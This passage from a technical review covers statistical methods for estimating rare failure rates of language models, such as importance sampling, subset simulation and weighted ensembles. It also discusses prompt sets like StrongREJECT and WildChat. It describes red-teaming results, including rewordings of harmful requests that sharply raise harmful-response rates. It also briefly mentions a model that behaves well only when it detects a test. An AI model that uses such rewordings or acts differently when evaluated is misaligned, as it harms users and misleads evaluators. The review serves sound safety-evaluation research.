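Mean squared error is a poor measure here. An estimate of one in 100,000 for a true probability of one in a billion is wrong by a factor of 10,000, yet its squared error is practically zero. Wu and Hilton instead used a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, which suits safety work, where underestimates are usually worse. The average losses over the eight distributions were:

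| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis-Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for random sampling, which would nearly always return zero. Importance sampling did best, but it was far from precise. Its loss of 1.48 is what an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high would score. Results also varied between distributions. On the four-layer model, the Metropolis-Hastings method scored 0.55 on one distribution and 2.30 on another, where a constant guess scored 2.49.

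Even these scores overstate how well the methods work. Many raw estimates were zero, for which the loss is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first fitted a curve that converted each method's outputs into better estimates. They fitted the curve for each target token using the true probabilities of the other tokens, which an evaluator testing a large model wouldn't have. On the other hand, they finished developing the methods on four distributions before trying the other four, and the ranking was much the same on both sets.

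The known probabilities also helped to explain the errors. When Wu and Hilton gave quadratic logit decomposition many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling. They concluded that the assumption of independence was limiting it. They remain interested in such methods because importance sampling returns zero if it finds no failures. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

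The independent-token method was best on the one-layer model but clearly behind on the four-layer one. Wu and Hilton think that larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. If so, the ranking of methods on a four-layer model may not hold for models with dozens of layers. Later work has used larger models and judged whole answers instead of single tokens.

### Arithmetic problems with clustered failures

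In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and gpt-oss-20b (with little reasoning) on school arithmetic. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They took nine word problems and varied the names and numbers to generate about 100,000 versions of each. Each model answered a problem between 4 and 24 times, and a failure meant that the majority answer was wrong.

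Failures clustered around a few values. In one problem, a juggler has a certain number of balls, some of which are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. The blue fraction was 2/7 in 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on this problem. In another problem, 81% of Gemini's failures involved the number 35.

The cross-entropy method finds such values automatically. It starts by drawing all values equally often. After each round, it moves the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards the values that appear in the failures. After ten rounds, Kim and colleagues used the resulting distribution for importance sampling, mixing in at least 10% of the original distribution so that no prompt's weight could exceed 10.

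The saving is the number of prompts that ordinary sampling needs divided by the number this method needs for an equally narrow 99% interval, counting the prompts used for learning. The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on one problem with 16 votes. With 4 votes on the same problem, there was almost no saving (1.06). The next-largest saving for any model was 17, and the median over all the published combinations with a 10% mixture was just under 3.

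An evaluator without a reference value might save less. Kim and colleagues tried many settings and kept only those whose intervals contained the reference value in at least 98 of 100 repeats, which is impossible when the true rate is unknown. The check is also loose, because a setting with true coverage of 95% would pass it 12% of the time.

The reference value is less reliable than its billion simulated votes suggest. To save computing, Kim and colleagues stored 16 to 40 answers per problem, which they considered enough, and drew the votes from these with replacement. Suppose Qwen gives the same wrong answer to a problem 30% of the time, and ties count as failures, as they did in the paper. A vote of 16 fresh answers would fail about 7% of the time. A vote of 16 drawn from 16 stored answers would fail about 15% of the time on average, because the stored set may already contain too many wrong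 answers. This could make the published failure rates too high, but it doesn't bias the comparison between sampling methods, which used the same stored answers.

Those rates still differed between models that looked equally accurate. With 16 votes on one problem, all three models were over 99.9% accurate, but gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of versions and Qwen on 0.061%. Differences of this size also matter for safety. Kim and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.0559% violations for GPT-5.2 Thinking on internal safety tests, which is more than 500 violations per million queries.

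A safety evaluator could use the same procedure on a template of harmful requests, but would probably save less. Majority voting removes occasional errors and leaves the consistent ones, which are easier to target, and Kim and colleagues expect smaller savings for single answers. Occasional errors matter for safety because users can ask repeatedly. If a prompt produces a harmful answer one time in five, a majority vote among 16 answers would almost never choose a harmful one, but a user who asked 16 times would have a 97% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

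Arithmetic answers can also be checked against known correct answers, while a safety evaluator needs a judge to decide which responses are failures. When failures are rare, most of the responses the judge flags may be false alarms. The cross-entropy method would treat those flags as real failures and concentrate on prompts whose responses the judge misclassifies.

### Reaching rare responses in steps

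The cross-entropy method can't start until it has found a failure. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, ten rounds of 1,000 prompts would find one only about 10% of the time. Subset simulation, a method from engineering, avoids this problem by using near-failures. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) introduces the idea with coin flips. Ten heads in a row are rare, but each head has a chance of one half, and multiplying the ten chances gives 1 in 1,024.

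*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this to whole responses with a system called RareTrap. The paper measures two kinds of failure other than harm. One is a response of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing, and the other is extreme repetition.

Subset simulation works by making small changes to a prompt, so RareTrap first needs a way to turn text into numbers that can change gradually. It draws 200 numbers from a normal distribution, and a fixed random transformation turns them into 40 points in the embedding space of a "surrogate" model, where each token has a position. The nearest token to each point goes into the prompt. The surrogate is usually a small open model. The tested model only has to answer the prompts, so the method also works on commercial models. The search then has four steps:

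1. Draw 1,000 prompts and measure the length of each response.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest responses. The shortest of these responses sets the first threshold, which a random prompt has about a 10% chance of reaching.
3. Change the kept prompts slightly, over and over, accepting a change only if the new response still reaches the threshold. This produces 900 more prompts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new set until at least a tenth of the prompts reach 20,000 tokens.

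If this takes m sets of N prompts, and n prompts in the last set reach the target, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = 0.1^{\,m-1} \times \frac{n}{N}$$

With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate for Qwen3-14B, the thresholds were 330, 562 and 20,000 tokens. The estimate was 0.394%, with 394 of the last 1,000 prompts reaching the target. The search used 2,800 responses. The same number of random prompts would have produced about 11 failures, so ordinary sampling would also have given a usable estimate, with a relative standard error of about 30%.

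Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models. In 16 of their 40 evaluations, failures were so common that 200 random prompts were enough and subset simulation wasn't needed. They also tested two commercial models from early 2026. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort did so on 0.034%. The Claude search used 3,700 responses. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one failure.

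### How Eshra and colleagues checked the rates

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with ordinary random sampling in four configurations, running RareTrap five times in each. In every configuration, the average of the five estimates fell within the 95% interval from random sampling, as did most of the individual estimates. They make no claim about accuracy at rates much lower than those they could check with random sampling. They also warn that ties, such as many responses of equal length, can bias the estimates.

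The results from Eshra and colleagues can also be checked without a reference value. With a fixed prompt distribution, responses that reach 100,000 tokens can't be more common than responses that reach 20,000. But when they repeated four of their length tests with higher thresholds, two of the estimates went up. The estimated rate for Nemotron-Nano-9B rose from 0.93% at 20,000 tokens to 1.5% at 100,000, and the estimate for Qwen3-14B almost doubled between 20,000 and 32,768. Either the estimates are noisy enough to hide the real decrease, or the random transformation used to generate the prompts differed between the tests.

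Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *SCARCE* that subset simulation can also be badly biased. They tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits, using a million random distortions of each image to find the reference failure rate. Standard subset simulation, with settings from an earlier study, gave an average failure rate of 0.96% when the true average was 0.40%. They attribute the error to thresholds that were too loose. Their own method uses a separately trained network to represent each image as a list of numbers, then scores the image by how close its numbers are to those of known failures. This method's average estimates were almost exactly right.

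A score of this kind would be useful for jailbreaks, which have no natural scale like response length. But Wang and colleagues' jailbreak test is weak evidence that it works. They measured how often an automated attacker succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, then multiplied that rate by an assumed share of attackers among users to get a reference value. With a success rate of 20% and one attacker per 1,000 users, the reference value is 0.02%, although nobody observed an event that rare. The estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, but those values were uncertain by about 28%.

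The method also uses labelled data to correct its result. It multiplies the result by the ratio of precision (the share of high-scoring responses that are jailbreaks) to recall (the share of jailbreaks that score highly). This ratio equals the true failure rate divided by the share of responses that score highly, so labelled data good enough to estimate the ratio could also be used to estimate the failure rate directly.

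### Different generators, different rates

The same model can have very different failure rates under two prompt generators. The table gives RareTrap's estimates of how often a response reaches 20,000 tokens, with the prompts based either on the tested model's own embeddings or on those of Qwen3-0.6B:

| Tested model | Own embeddings | Qwen3-0.6B embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
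| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Eshra and colleagues therefore call their figures reference measures and say that they don't estimate how common these failures are in actual use. They recommend using the same generator to compare models, but the size of a difference can still depend on the generator's settings. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B produced overlong responses about 14 times as often as Qwen3-14B when prompts were 20 tokens long, and about 300 times as often when they were 80 tokens long. DeepSeek was worse at every length, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the ratio.

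Few users send 40 unrelated tokens to a chatbot, and Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of RareTrap's initial prompts. For some purposes, prompts don't need to resemble real ones. Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution that gives every possible input at least a tiny probability. An evaluator could use it to find out whether a model would ever do something catastrophic, including a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. The estimated probability would be a poor guide to how often this would happen in use, but any value clearly above zero would be a warning.

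Prompts can be more natural and still come from an exactly defined distribution. Wu and Hilton propose defining the distribution with a generative model. Such a model gives every prompt a probability that an evaluator can calculate token by token. The evaluator would still have to check whether prompts generated to imitate users resemble the ones users send.

Small mismatches between generated and real prompts matter most when failures cluster, which is also when importance sampling saves the most samples. In the juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. If 2/7 appeared ten times as often in real use as in the template, the failure rate would be about eight times as high. If it never appeared, the rate would fall by about four-fifths.

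## Real prompts sampled many times

Requests written by people don't depend on a template or generator, but nobody knows in advance how often a model will fail on them. Sampling thousands of responses to the same request can provide a reference failure rate for checking methods that use less compute.

### Ten thousand responses to each request

Angell and colleagues used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without any jailbreak wording. They drew 10,000 responses to each request from each of five open models, more than 15 million in all. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 1. A judge scored every response from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. For comparison, they also took one "greedy" response per request, for which the model picks the most probable token at every step. The table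 gives the share of requests with at least one harmful response:

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response in 10,000, not the failure rate. The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B may therefore include many requests on which it almost never fails. The comparison also changes both the number of responses and the temperature. Even so, one greedy response per request would have missed most of the requests on which these models can fail. More samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

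Counting requests in this way is very sensitive to false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one in a set of 10,000 safe responses 63% of the time. Olmo-3-7B had flags on 17.9% of its requests, so if the judge's false-positive rate were the same for every request and model, it could be at most about 2 in 100,000. At that rate, false alarms alone would flag at most about 18% of Llama's requests, far fewer than the 74% that were flagged. But models word their refusals differently, so the judge may make more mistakes on some models than on others.

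### Weighting responses from a less safe variant

Wu and Hilton applied importance sampling to the choice of prompts. Angell and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and sampled responses from a variant of the target model that produces harmful outputs more often.

Let h(x) equal 1 if the judge labels response x harmful and 0 otherwise. The per-prompt failure probability q is the total probability of all harmful responses under the target model. Multiplying and dividing each term by the variant's probability leaves the sum unchanged:

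$$q = \sum_x P_{\text{target}}(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x P_{\text{variant}}(x)\,\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{variant}}(x)}\,h(x)$$

The second sum is an average over responses from the variant, so an evaluator can estimate it from k such responses:

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(x_i)\,h(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{variant}}(x)}$$

Suppose the target gives a harmful response one time in 10,000, and the variant makes every harmful response 2,000 times as likely. The variant then fails 20% of the time, and each failure has a weight of 1/2,000. About 100 of every 500 responses from the variant are harmful, which gives an estimate of 100/2,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. A sample of 500 responses from the target would contain no failures 95% of the time.

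Real weights are much less even. A model generates a response token by token, so the response's weight is the product of one probability ratio per token. If the two models' probabilities typically differ by 10% at each of 200 tokens, independently of each other, the weights typically vary by a factor of about 4 in either direction. A hundred failures with such uneven weights give an estimate only about as precise as 14 failures with equal weights. The variant that fails most often therefore isn't necessarily the best one, because the target may hardly ever give the same harmful responses. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the requests to choose a variant with a low expected error, then used that variant for all the requests. The method requires access to the target's parameters, so outside evaluators can't apply it to most commercial models.

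### Agreement with brute force

With 1,000 responses per request from the variant, most estimates on StrongREJECT were close to the brute-force values from 10,000 responses. Angell and colleagues conclude that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. They also tested the method on two target models for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (made-up facts), using 20 leading but harmless questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with sycophancy, the rarer trait.

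The paper doesn't report how many requests had estimates that disagreed with brute force, and its comparison leaves out every request whose reference value was zero. For Olmo-3-7B, 82% of requests produced no harmful response in 10,000 (see the table above), so the comparison uses only about 56 of the 313 requests. For Phi-4 it uses about 85.

Leaving out requests with no observed failures also distorts the comparison for the rest. Suppose a request has a true failure probability of 1 in 100,000. Brute-force sampling will find no failures about nine times in ten, and the request will be left out. Otherwise the reference value will be at least 1 in 10,000, so even a perfect estimate will appear at least ten times too low. Some of the disagreements at low probabilities may therefore come from errors in the reference values.

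Estimates of zero cause a different problem, because Angell and colleagues measure error by the logarithm of the ratio between estimate and reference, which is undefined at zero. They therefore replace any value below one in a million with one in a million. If the reference is 1 in 1,000, ordinary sampling with 500 responses finds no failures 61% of the time, and the replacement makes the estimate look 1,000 times too low. With a minimum of 1 in 10,000, it would look only ten times too low. The size of importance sampling's advantage on this measure therefore depends partly on the minimum chosen.

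Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. For a true probability q and an estimate q̂, it is

$$\int_q^{\hat q} \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite. Values of α above 1.5 penalise underestimates more than overestimates, and values below 1.5 do the reverse. With ε at 0 and α at 2, the loss is the same as the one Wu and Hilton used. Parulekar and Liu tested several methods on Wu and Hilton's problem of estimating how often small models output rare tokens. When the two penalties were about equal, their own method did best on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. Quadratic logit decomposition, which tends to overestimate, could do better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. An evaluator should therefore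 decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate before comparing methods.

### How much a brute-force reference can confirm

As the first section explained, a brute-force reference becomes less precise as failures become rarer. For 10,000 responses, the binomial formulas give:

| True failure probability | Expected failures | Chance of no failures | Standard error relative to the truth |
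|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | practically 0 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | less than 0.01% | 32% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 316% |

If brute force finds one failure, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Any estimate in that range is consistent with the brute-force result, although the ends differ by a factor of about 220. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their brute-force values are less reliable for such requests. They also report that importance sampling can estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, but at that level, agreement with brute force on a single request is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

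Pooling requests would make a stronger test. Suppose importance sampling estimates a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 for each of 50 requests. Then 500,000 responses from the target model to these requests should contain about 50 failures, give or take 7. The evaluator would have to include requests that produced no failures in the total. They could use half of the importance samples to pick the 50 requests and the other half to estimate their failure probabilities, so that chance errors in the first half don't affect the comparison. This test could show that the estimates are right on average, but individual estimates might still be badly wrong.

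A simulation with a known failure rate could reveal errors in individual estimates. The experimenter would replace the target and the variant with two explicit random procedures and set the target's failure probability at 1 in 10,000. Suppose there are two kinds of harmful response, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000 under the target. The variant produces the first kind 20% of the time and the second kind once in 10,000 responses. With 500 samples, 95% of runs contain no response of the second kind. Their estimates are close to 1 in 20,000, half the true rate, with a standard error of about 9%, so their 95% intervals almost always miss the true rate. In most of the other runs, a single response of the second kind has such a large weight that the estimate is about ten times too high. The method is unbiased because its estimates average to the true rate over all runs, but only about 5%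 of its intervals contain that rate.

Thousands of simulated runs would easily reveal this problem. Sampling a real prompt 10,000 times would probably miss it, because the responses would contain no failures 61% of the time if the failure probability were 1 in 20,000, and 37% of the time if it were 1 in 10,000.

### Methods that don't need an unsafe variant

Other methods favour promising responses before they are complete. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) guides partial responses with a learned prediction of how they will turn out. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the learning step in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They group partial responses by signals from inside the model, then copy some and discard others while keeping each group's total weight the same.

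Suppose 1,000 partial responses each have a weight of 1/1,000, and 10 of them look likely to become harmful. The method could continue with 500 copies drawn from those 10 and 500 drawn from the other 990. Each copy from the first group now has a weight of 1/50,000, so that group still has a total weight of 1%. If 25 of these copies become harmful and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 25/50,000, or 0.05%. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary responses would contain 0.5 failures on average. However, the 25 failures come from only 10 partial responses, so they provide less information than 25 independent failures would.

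Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the evaluator groups the partial responses. As in the simulation example, an unbiased method can still be far off in most runs, so the evaluator also has to measure its error. Because all the text comes from the original model, an evaluator who changes the definition of failure can reuse the same responses.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the failure probability. The method treats the possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds a token with a known probability. A search expands the branches that look most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The total can't exceed the true failure probability, because unexplored branches can only add to it. The proof requires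 that a harmful response stays harmful whatever text follows.

In one test, Llama-3.2-3B generated 1,000 tokens in response to a harmful request. The search found a lower bound on the failure probability of about 6 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no failures, which gave a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0% to 4.9%. For a request to Phi-4, the best lower bound was about 3 in 100 trillion. If users sent that request a billion times a day, this bound would imply an average of at least one failure about every 90 years.

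Nazeri and colleagues support the bounds with a proof and with comparisons at equal cost, but neither measures how far the bounds lie below the true probabilities. A toy model with 50 possible tokens and 5-token responses could be used to measure this gap, because it has 312.5 million possible responses, few enough to calculate the exact failure probability by adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The bounds also depend on the definition of harm. In three of the four published experiments, a response counted as harmful if it contained one of a few listed words, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would also count as harmful.

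### Temperature and sampling depth

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) presents a method in which an evaluator draws fewer samples per prompt but compares several temperatures. The name "Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing" comes from reliability engineering, where engineers use heat or voltage to make faults appear sooner. In a first test on Gemma 3N E4B, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. In a shorter paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater also checked that each prompt had produced 100 unique samples at each temperature.

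The main test ran four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. It sampled responses to each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. The failure rates of GPT-4o, Gemma 3N E4B and Qwen 2.5 7B changed little with temperature. GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, so a higher temperature doesn't always make failures more common.

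The definition of failure helps to explain this fall. Broadwater's judge distinguished harmful responses from incoherent ones and from responses that didn't explicitly refuse a harmful request. At temperature 0, the failure rates under three definitions were:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Also responses without an explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
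| Also incoherent responses | 19.5% | 7.8% |

The temperature comparison used the broadest definition of failure, which includes incoherent responses. Other kinds of failure made up only 1.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's responses, so most of the 5-point fall in its failure rate must have come from fewer incoherent responses. The definition also affects how the models compare, since Gemma's failure rate is 2.5 times GPT-OSS-20B's under the broadest definition and over 11 times under the middle one.

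Broadwater contrasts these rates with a shallow test of three responses per prompt at temperature 0, in which Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. A safe response scored 1, a missing refusal 0.5 and any other failure 0. By the same scoring, the 100-response results would be about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B. Chance is unlikely to explain Gemma's gap of 0.10, which is about six standard errors for a test of 270 responses. More samples make an average failure rate more precise but don't systematically raise it, so the two tests probably differed in something besides the number of samples.

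More samples help identify which prompts can fail. Broadwater found that the estimates became stable after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. This may be enough for common failures, but a prompt with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would produce no failures in 50 samples 95% of the time.

### The same request in other words

An accurate estimate for one wording may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3, another language model, to reword each StrongREJECT request 25 times without trying to get round the target's safeguards. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests, leaving 309 requests and 7,725 new wordings. Using importance sampling, they found that these ordinary changes could shift the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from 1.3 in 10 million to 28% with the most harmful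 rewording.

The smallest estimates are too low to check by repeated sampling. Phi-4's estimate for another request rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, but the true increase could be much smaller if the variant rarely produced the kinds of harmful response that Phi-4 would give. Picking the highest of 25 estimates also favours those that are too high by chance.

Angell and colleagues therefore drew fresh responses from the target models, 100 per wording, for a subset of 100 requests. The table shows how many requests produced at least one harmful response:

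| Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

These responses weren't used to choose the rewordings, so the increase didn't come from picking the highest estimates. Some of it may come from changes in meaning, although Angell and colleagues found the rewordings generally equivalent. In one case, a request for a letter threatening someone's family became a request for a "hostile note", which a model might reasonably write more often.

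A model's average failure probability across wordings can depend almost entirely on one wording. If users chose equally often among 25 wordings of the xenophobia request, and Llama-3.1-8B failed 28% of the time on one and never on the others, its average would be 1.1%, about 86,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

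## Whether a prompt set represents actual use

Llama-3.1-8B's average of 1.1% on the xenophobia request holds only if users choose each of the 25 wordings equally often. If hardly anyone uses the most harmful wording, the failure rate in actual use is far lower, and sampling more responses wouldn't reveal this. An evaluator also needs to know what people ask and how often.

### One model, two mixes of prompts

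Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 5% of risky ones. A test with equal numbers of both has a failure rate of 2.55%. If 99% of users' prompts are ordinary, the failure rate in use is about 0.15%, about a seventeenth of the rate on the test. With 4,000 test prompts and a perfect judge, a 95% interval typically runs from 2.1% to 3.0%. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the test's rate of 2.55%, which is correct coverage, but practically none would contain the 0.15% rate in use.

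An evaluator who knows how common each type of prompt is in use can correct the estimate:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{use}} = \sum_k u_k\,\hat\theta_k$$

Here u_k is the share of type k in use, and θ̂_k is that type's failure rate in the test. The example gives 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5%, or 0.149%. Weighting each prompt by its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test, as in importance sampling, gives the same result. Ordinary prompts get a weight of 1.98 and risky ones 0.02.

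Reweighting removes the bias but can leave a very imprecise estimate. With 200 prompts of each type, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points, which is larger than the failure rate being estimated. Nearly all of this error comes from the ordinary prompts, which produce no failures in 82% of such tests. Drawing 400 prompts at random from actual use would lower the standard error slightly, to 0.19 points. The best split of 400 prompts, about 374 ordinary and 26 risky, lowers it to 0.17 points. Many safety tests instead consist mostly of risky prompts.

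The shares also have to be right. If risky prompts make up 3% of use instead of 1%, the failure rate is 0.25%. And the formula assumes that the risky prompts in the test fail as often as the risky prompts users send. If the test's writers kept only the wordings that caused the most failures, 5% may be much too high.

Reweighting can't correct for a type of prompt that the test lacks, because there is no measured failure rate to put into the formula. Suppose 0.5% of actual use is in a language that the test leaves out, and failures on all other prompts contribute 0.15 percentage points to the overall rate. The failure rate in the missing language could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be anything from 0.15% to 0.65%. An evaluator can calculate this range only if they know how common the missing type is.

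Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same argument about tests in which nothing fails. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the evaluator can put a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on its failure rate for prompts of that kind. The result gives no upper bound on the failure rate in actual use, because the model may fail on prompts that users send often but the test almost never includes. To apply the bound to actual use, the evaluator needs some further reason to believe that the test prompts are distributed like the prompts users send.

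### Where common prompt sets come from

Two of the studies above used *RealToxicityPrompts* for their tests on real prompts. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built it from a collection of about 8 million English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They used an automated classifier, Perspective API, to score the text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Because toxic text is fairly rare online, they took 25,000 sentences from each of four equal toxicity bands, then cut each sentence in half to make a prompt. The set therefore represents the openings of English sentences on pages popular with Reddit users, with toxic sentences heavily overrepresented, rather than requests people wrote to a chatbot.

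The published results show that this selection can be hard to undo. Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of each prompt from several models. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones. The set has 21,744 toxic and 77,272 non-toxic prompts, so the overall figure is 58%. Only 2.1% of documents in the source collection are toxic, and applying that share to the prompts lowers the figure to 51%.

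But this correction is probably too small. Half of the original sentences were toxic as a whole, while only 22% of the prompts are, so at least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must be openings of toxic sentences. A model may well continue these with toxic text, and they would be far rarer among ordinary non-toxic prompts. Reweighting by the four bands of the original sentences would correct for this better, but it requires a separate result for each band.

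The Jigsaw comments, used to test judge corrections, are also text that people wrote for each other, on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They are a reasonable sample of what a Wikipedia moderator might see, but they contain no requests for help with anything harmful.

StrongREJECT and SafeRLHF consist largely of harmful requests. *AutoRed* (2025) describes the StrongREJECT prompts as mostly handwritten and carefully filtered. *Chain of Risk* (2026) includes SafeRLHF in a pool of seven public sources of harmful requests and jailbreaks. No population of users sends such prompts in these proportions, so a failure rate on either set is conditional on a user making this kind of request. To estimate the failure rate in actual use, an evaluator would also need to know how often users make such requests and how they word them.

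Handwritten sets also depend on what their writers thought of. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), institutions in the Global North create the overwhelming majority of such datasets. If nobody includes prompts about the experiences of migrants or young people, for example, the harms specific to them may go unexamined. Reweighting cannot correct for this, because the absent prompts are missing types in the sense above.

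### Logs of real conversations

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are closer to actual use, because people typed the prompts to get an answer from a chatbot. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from the Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena, two websites where people could try out language models. Some visitors were probably testing the models rather than using them for work.

*WildChat* (2024) describes a dataset of over a million conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Users got free access, without needing an account, in exchange for their conversations. The researchers removed personal details and replaced IP addresses with codes. Later versions of the dataset are several times larger.

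The conditions of access affected who took part. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) explains that users had to agree twice to the collection and publication of their conversations. People with a sensitive medical or legal question may have gone elsewhere, although some users shared private information anyway. Free access without a login may also have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content. The log may therefore contain too few sensitive prompts and too many risky ones, and nobody can tell from it alone whether its failure rate is higher or lower than the rate for ChatGPT users in general.

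A few heavy users can also produce a large share of a log's conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which compares WildChat with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, left out 3,099 coded addresses that had produced 677,000 conversations. These were less than 0.2% of addresses but produced about 21% of conversations, averaging about 218 each, compared with 1.4 for the remaining 1.8 million addresses. If their conversations had a failure rate of 2% and the rest 0.1%, including them would raise the overall rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The paper also reports huge spikes in daily traffic late in the period and presents its results about individual users cautiously. One person may use several addresses, and *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) links conversations that appear to come from the same person. It also notes that the latest version of WildChat leaves out some users who asked for removal, so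 evaluators should say which version they used to estimate a failure rate.

Filtering changes the mix of prompts again. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) studies what users ask about these two subjects and excludes conversations that are not in English or that carry a toxicity flag. These exclusions may suit its purpose, but a safety failure rate from the remaining prompts would leave out many of the most likely failures. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, uses only WildChat prompts labelled as safe and takes its unsafe prompts from S-Eval, a collection that applies ten attack strategies to each harmful request. *TRACE* then samples 1% of each of 20 groups, sorted by language and risk category, to get 1,993 prompts. The sample covers every risk category, but its balance of safe and unsafe prompts reflects the sizes of the two collections, and it leaves out the unsafe requests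 that WildChat users wrote.

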